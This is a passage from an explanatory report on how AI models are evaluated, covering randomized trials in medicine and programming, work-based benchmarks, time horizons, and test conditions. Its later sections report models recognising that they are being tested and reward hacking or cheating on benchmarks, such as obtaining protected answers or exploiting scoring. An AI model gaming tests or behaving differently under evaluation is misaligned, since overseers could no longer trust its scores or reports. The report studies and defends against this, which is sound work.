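| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

When C and D join the table, B takes the lead from A, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this, but the test with the widest spread of scores would then have the most influence. Hardt points out that voting theory offers no perfect solution, and that the more varied the tests are, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes such as the addition of C and D.

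Models are also beginning to surpass the people who mark their answers. Other models can do the marking, but they are biased towards their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of human marks. According to Hardt, however, when the tested model is at least as good as the model marking it, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

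A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough. A hospital could choose the top model out of ten and still not know whether it gives patients safe advice.

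## Trials with users and real work

The hospital could test this by giving the model to some patients and comparing their outcomes with those of the others. Outcomes like these are needed to check a test's criterion validity, and more tests cannot replace them. Two tests that give the model every relevant fact may produce similar results and still fail to predict how well it works with patients, who leave facts out.

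In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the model. If there are enough participants, the groups differ only in the help they get, so a large difference in results must come from that help. But the help includes the software around the model, what users type, whether they believe the answer, and their workplace's rules, as well as the model itself. A trial measures all of these together, which is useful to a hospital deciding what to buy but makes it harder to tell how good the model is.

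### Members of the public and medical advice

In 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 1,298 British adults, described in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

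One group used GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the full written scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
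| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which puts its share at just under half. All four groups chose the best course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

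The table shows that the models named a relevant condition less often when talking with participants than when they had the full text of the scenario. This was because participants often described only part of it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Participants were hardly better at picking out the models' correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in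 a dark room.

Participants were paid £2.25 to act a part, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. They also had to consult the model at least once per scenario, even if they would have preferred a search engine. The trial is good evidence that these models did not help ordinary people judge such scenarios, but it can't show effects on health.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

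To see whether exam scores predicted how well participants did when using the models, Bean and colleagues tested all three models on 236 questions about the medical conditions in their scenarios. The questions came from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but across the scenarios their scores were largely unrelated to participants' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got that scenario right.

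The gap between 80% and 20% is less informative than it looks, because the two percentages come from different tasks. The lack of correlation is better evidence, but it is also limited. If the 236 questions are spread evenly, each scenario has about 24, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points. The participants' results, with 60 responses per model and scenario, have a standard error of about 6 points. This much noise would hide a weak correlation. The comparison also mostly concerns which scenarios go badly. Three models are too few to show whether a model with a higher exam score helps people more, which is what a buyer wants to know.

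Companies sometimes replace human testers with a second language model that plays the patient, which is much cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their success rate at this in each scenario was unrelated to people's, and their success rate at choosing the best course of action was only weakly related. Their choices also varied less than people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

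### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, beat doctors at diagnosis by a wide margin. The system works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. It scored 83% on a benchmark of complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with references | Doctors without references |
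|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. The doctor or AI system first gets two or three sentences about the patient. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the doctor or system orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would reveal that it was the wrong test to order. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

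Another language model scores how closely the final diagnosis matches the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would hardly change. The model's scores agreed well with those of Microsoft's own doctors.

MAI-DxO is software that has a language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks for errors. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 on its own treated antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and reached the right one for $795.

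Across all the cases in that version, however, o3 alone scored 78.6% and the standard panel scored 81.9%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the model, while the panel cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735.

The doctors worked under harder conditions than they would in normal practice. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. The doctors could not use search engines, partly because the published answers are online. In the *Science* version, some doctors could use textbooks and online references, and they scored 14 points higher than doctors who could not. That version still did not include teams of specialists. None of the test cases involves a healthy patient, so the cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none.

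### Why the two medical studies differ

| | Oxford trial | Microsoft study |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what information comes up | A member of the public | The AI system or a doctor |
| Who supplies it | The same person, in their own words | A language model with the full file |
| Who makes the final judgement | The member of the public | The AI system or a doctor |
| Compared with | People using their usual sources | Generalist doctors |

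The Oxford trial tested whether a chatbot improves on what people would otherwise do at home. The Microsoft study compared how often an AI system and generalist doctors reached the published diagnosis when both could request information from the same case file. The two findings can both be right, and the Oxford models also did very well when they were given the facts directly, without a user relaying them.

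MAI-DxO asks its own questions, which addresses one of the failures in the Oxford study, where participants did not know which symptoms mattered. The simulation also removes the case summary. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health team, told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). But the gatekeeper replies accurately and in clinical language, while a frightened patient may misunderstand a question, forget a symptom, or ignore the system's answer.

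The same caution applies to a separate study of emergency diagnoses. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, but the researchers gave the model the patients' profiles and histories.

Microsoft plans to have patients at a Boston hospital talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently. This would test the system with real patients, but it would still measure only agreement with doctors. A further trial would be needed to find out whether using the system improves patients' health.

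### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Programming offers outcomes that are easier to measure, such as how long a job takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each job, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could choose to work without AI.

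The measure was

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time without AI) − 1

so a job that takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it gives −20%. Because the programmers listed the jobs before the coin toss, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. Quality mattered too. On SWE-bench Verified, a fix only has to pass hidden tests, but these programmers normally had to satisfy another developer on the project.

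| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

AI slowed the programmers down, but they believed it had sped them up. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few people, and METR gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers or to later models. The programmers' misjudgment matters beyond this study because many claims about AI at work come from asking people how much time they save.

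### What happened when METR repeated the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), point towards a speed-up. Tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%), but both intervals include zero.

METR itself considers these figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. This can make the measured time saving too low. For example, a programmer might have ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, but the programmer submits only the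 seven, the trial measures a saving of 10% instead of 31%.

Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, but calls the data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

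Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but respondents may again misjudge AI's effect. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which all participants spent up to eight hours on the same task, making a program for training a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Participants couldn't withhold tasks from the study, and all of them had AI. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it can't show how much either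 model helps compared with having no AI.

### More code than releases

Faster programming does not guarantee much more finished software, because a release also needs planning, review and testing. In an invented example, writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part four times as fast while everything else stays the same. A release then takes

0.6 + 0.4 / 4 = 0.7

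of the time it used to, so a team can produce only about 43% more of them. The rest of the work has become the bottleneck.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for such bottlenecks in records from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at recent adopters with changes at companies that had not yet adopted the tools. Coding productivity rose, but output and employment did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code changes.

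If output is low only because a company has too few reviewers, that is weak evidence about the model. But if reviewers send back more changes, the code may be worse because of the model or how people use it. Chen and Stratton allow for this by letting AI affect the quality of code as well as the speed of writing it. A study that counts only releases can't distinguish a shortage of reviewers from worse code.

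### Tests made from paid work

Some researchers build tests from paid jobs. The items in these tests are much closer to real work than exam questions are, but the tests aren't trials because they have no users.

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. The test covers 44 mostly desk-based occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and has released stronger models since.

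The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. On average, a project had taken 29 hours and cost about $630. Human evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. All the agents tested then are now out of date.

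These two results from the same autumn can be so far apart because the tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval tasks take professionals about seven hours on average, and most end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Remote Labor Index projects are longer, and many need software for design, sound or video. A model could write excellent reports and still be unable to deliver a working animation. Both tests provide the client's wishes in writing, so neither measures whether a model can find out what a client wants.

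METR's time horizons put tasks of different lengths on one scale. METR collected mostly software tasks that a program can score and timed skilled people on many of them. It then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 88% chance on a 15-minute task and a 12% chance on a four-hour one. These lengths are the time a person would take, and the model may finish the same task in minutes.

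When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, which was so wide because the collection had too few tasks that such a model would fail. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

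A model's time horizon is also a poor predictor of how much the model helps someone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the tools in METR's first programmer trial, where jobs took two hours on average. Its horizon implies that it would fail more than half of such jobs alone, but a programmer might still benefit from its partial work, or might lose time checking and repairing it.

### Results that are old when they appear

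Trials are slow. Bean and colleagues collected their data by October 2024, submitted the paper in May 2025 and published it in 2026. By then, much stronger models had replaced all three they tested. The researchers say newer models may do better, but that it is unclear whether the improvement would help real users.

The details of a trial can suggest which of its results will hold for newer models. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases on its own, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by at most about 5 points. A newer model would help people much more by asking about missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation. A licensing exam tests neither skill, because the question supplies the symptoms and only a marking program processes the answer.

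Small samples are harder to work around. The Oxford trial had over a thousand participants but only ten scenarios, and results varied a lot between scenarios, so ten others might have given a different average. The first programmer trial had many tasks but only 16 people. Repeating such trials with every new model would help, but METR found in its second attempt that this gets harder as people become unwilling to work without AI.

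### Whether exam scores or ability estimates predict better

None of these studies compared exam scores with ability estimates as predictors of the same outcome, so it is still unknown which predict better. Bean and colleagues found almost no relation between performance on exam questions and results with users, but they did not test ability estimates. Ho and colleagues found that a general capability score predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. However, time horizons are themselves test results, and the comparison did not involve people using a model for real work. None of the trials used ability profiles.

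None of these trials had enough models to compare exam scores directly with ability profiles as predictors of how well people do with a model. Researchers could try this by randomly assigning people to ten models with known scores and profiles. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so only a strong relation would show up clearly. Telling two good predictors apart would take even more models.

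Paying participants to test ten models would cost about £7,200, at the Oxford rate of £2.25 each and about 320 people per model. Following real patients or clients long enough to see their outcomes would cost far more.

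## How test conditions change what a model shows

Trials are expensive, so people will keep judging most models by test scores, and testers must choose the conditions for each test. A model that succeeds without cheating can do the task under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the conditions may have hindered it, as they hindered GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and attempts that testers give a model so that it can show what it can do.

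Cognitive scientists also separate capability, which they call competence, from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It adds that researchers who study language models worry almost entirely about the first kind of mismatch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case of the second kind, in which a model that can't answer a false-belief question in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right ending of the story.

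A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model's defenders could blame every failure on the test conditions, nobody could show that it lacked one. To settle whether a condition caused the failure, researchers can change that condition and rerun the test on the same model.

### Token limits

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues varied the number of tokens a model may use in one run. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks.

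| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

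The rows can't be compared directly, because the limit rose about 78-fold on Humanity's Last Exam but less than twofold on the two programming tests. The HealthBench result is more informative, since scores barely improved even when the limit rose 625-fold. The two large gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

How a run ends can help explain why the model failed. When the models got no feedback on their answers, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs ended because the model ran out of tokens. On each of the other four benchmarks, fewer than 8% of runs ended this way, and the rest ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. A model that runs out of tokens might have succeeded with more, but one that repeats the same wrong answer probably needs a different kind of help, if it can solve the task at all.

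Low limits can also hide progress. As the limit grew on FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early, while those of later models generally kept rising. A tester who kept the old limit would have underestimated the newer models' lead.

### The software around the model

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models, each with three harnesses, which agent developers often call scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting, one split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one had the model write a full plan before acting.

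On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 if they count as wrong answers. With those runs excluded, Opus had the largest gap of the three Anthropic models on these questions, although it was the strongest of them and Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The simplest harness also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so the results are a poor guide to their best performance.

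Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into eliciting a model's abilities. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Another study he cites compared 33 harnesses and found that scores shifted but the order of the models stayed stable. A test with a mediocre harness may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but not for ruling out a dangerous ability, because that depends on the score itself.

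### Several attempts

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it fails five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

and with ten tries it would be 89%. The extra tries are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer with good tests can run five versions of a program and keep the one that works. A patient with five different diagnoses can only pick one, and a random pick is right 20% of the time, as before. Taking the most common answer helps if the wrong answers are scattered. If the model makes the same mistake on 40% of its tries, though, more tries only make that mistake more likely to win.

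The formula also holds only if the model has the same chance of success on every problem. A model that averages 20% could instead always solve one problem in five and never solve the others, and five tries would then still give 20%. Real results seem to lie in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of those it sometimes solved, it would solve 50% of all the tasks on one try and about 66% within five, compared with 97% within five if it had a 50% chance on every task.

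McFadyen and colleagues let models submit as many answers as they liked. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for code or formal proofs, which a computer can check, but much less so for open questions that call for expert judgement.

Even the 9.3 points depend on lenient scoring, which counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. Without feedback, counting only the first or the last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. HealthBench scores fell most, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

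The team also split a fixed number of tokens among ten separate runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one run succeeded on 60.6% of questions, compared with 41.7% for a single long run. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse because each run got only a tenth of the tokens.

### Models that recognise a test

People behave differently when they know they are being tested, and models may too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured whether models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. They showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. AUROC, the measure used earlier for predictions of success, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, which means that the best model,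 given one record of each kind, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at recognizing tests.

Some of the models' scores may have little to do with recognising tests. The test records were mostly chats, while the ordinary ones included more agent sessions. A program that called every chat a test and every agent session ordinary use would get an AUROC of about 0.60. The writing style of the model in the record also affected the judgements. The scores are still well above 0.60, so the models must also have used other clues.

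The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. It did not show whether they think about being tested unprompted or act on it. Recognizing an exam or ability test is harmless in itself, because human candidates also know they are sitting an exam, and testers want the model to do its best. The score loses its meaning if the model deliberately does badly or looks for the answer key instead of solving the problem.

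Test conditions are a harder problem for tests of behaviour, because these are meant to show what a model does when nobody is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment. The model's responses had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

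### Scores without the skill

A model can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring program or finding the answers, in which case the score doesn't show that it has the tested ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats this as separate from recognising a test, because an agent can come across a scoring flaw while trying to finish its task. The two can occur together. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the protected answers.

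METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models reward hacked while showing that they knew users wouldn't want it. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, how it counted runs with reward hacking determined the result.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
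| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving it out removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of Opus.

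AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives attempt rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model. With that many runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models. When AISI asked the models about their actions, the models called those actions wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules.

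Most attempts to cheat may fail. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed its older test records in late 2025 and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most benchmarks. Five of o4-mini's successes on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified weren't real repairs, and counting them would have raised its score by about one percentage point.

Exploitable scoring can cause much larger errors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an auditing program that got nearly perfect scores on most of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. Their repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks on four of the benchmarks from nearly all to under 10%. Instructing models to produce valid results seems to help less. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), whose designers planted shortcuts in the tasks, seven agents exploited the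 scoring in 57.1% of runs, and instructions that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points.

### Fair comparisons with people

Human scores also depend on test conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on the first ARC puzzles, describes its average as what a paid internet worker will typically do at the given rate of pay. Higher pay for correct answers, less time or a different group of people could each have changed that average. People and models also often get different instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people may get practice trials and attention checks, while models get only the question.

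METR compares models with people more carefully to estimate its time horizons. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who average about five years' experience. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models and asks them to work as fast as they can. Their times are probably still longer than those of someone who already knows the project, so METR compares them to the times of a new employee or a freelancer. For most tasks it averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up.

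Whether a model and a person should be tested under equal conditions depends on the purpose of the test. To compare their abilities, a tester should give both the same time, tools and number of attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem per try looks worse than a person who solves half the problems, but it looks better if it gets five tries and a way to recognise success. To decide who should do a job, it makes more sense to let each work as they normally would and compare cost and quality. A hospital choosing between a model and doctors would want to see how the doctors perform with search engines, which those in Microsoft's study could not use.

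Readers often can't tell which comparison they are looking at. A second paper titled *Position*, by Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), reviews 115 sets of human results used to judge AI models and concludes that the methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable claims of "super-human" performance. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable gaps.

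### Stated budgets and inspected runs

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores at different token limits instead of a single number, along with the rules on attempts and feedback. They also recommend comparing old and new models at the same limits, over a wide range. Their results suggest that this would change the conclusions on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam but make little difference on HealthBench.

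CAISI asks testers to inspect transcripts (the records of what a model did in each run), close loopholes, state the rules in the prompt, and agree on which tools a benchmark allows. It also warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating. Someone who read a random 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts would have had a 59% chance of missing all five false successes. Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, so testers use language models to search them, and then the testers check the findings. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes joint guidance with AISI and other testers on how to build these search tools and test their accuracy.

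Some developers and benchmark makers already review test runs for cheating. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer found and repaired weaknesses in all four agent benchmarks it used, then reviewed its runs and found no significant cheating. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, language models read every run and people checked each finding that counted. Its makers published the deliberate exploits, the scores these had earned, and eleven borderline cases they decided not to count, so readers who disagree can recalculate the results.

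Inspecting test runs can change a score slightly or show that it is unreliable. Anthropic improved its checks on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's best multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Inspection showed that METR had no reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability score, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in those results. It expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.
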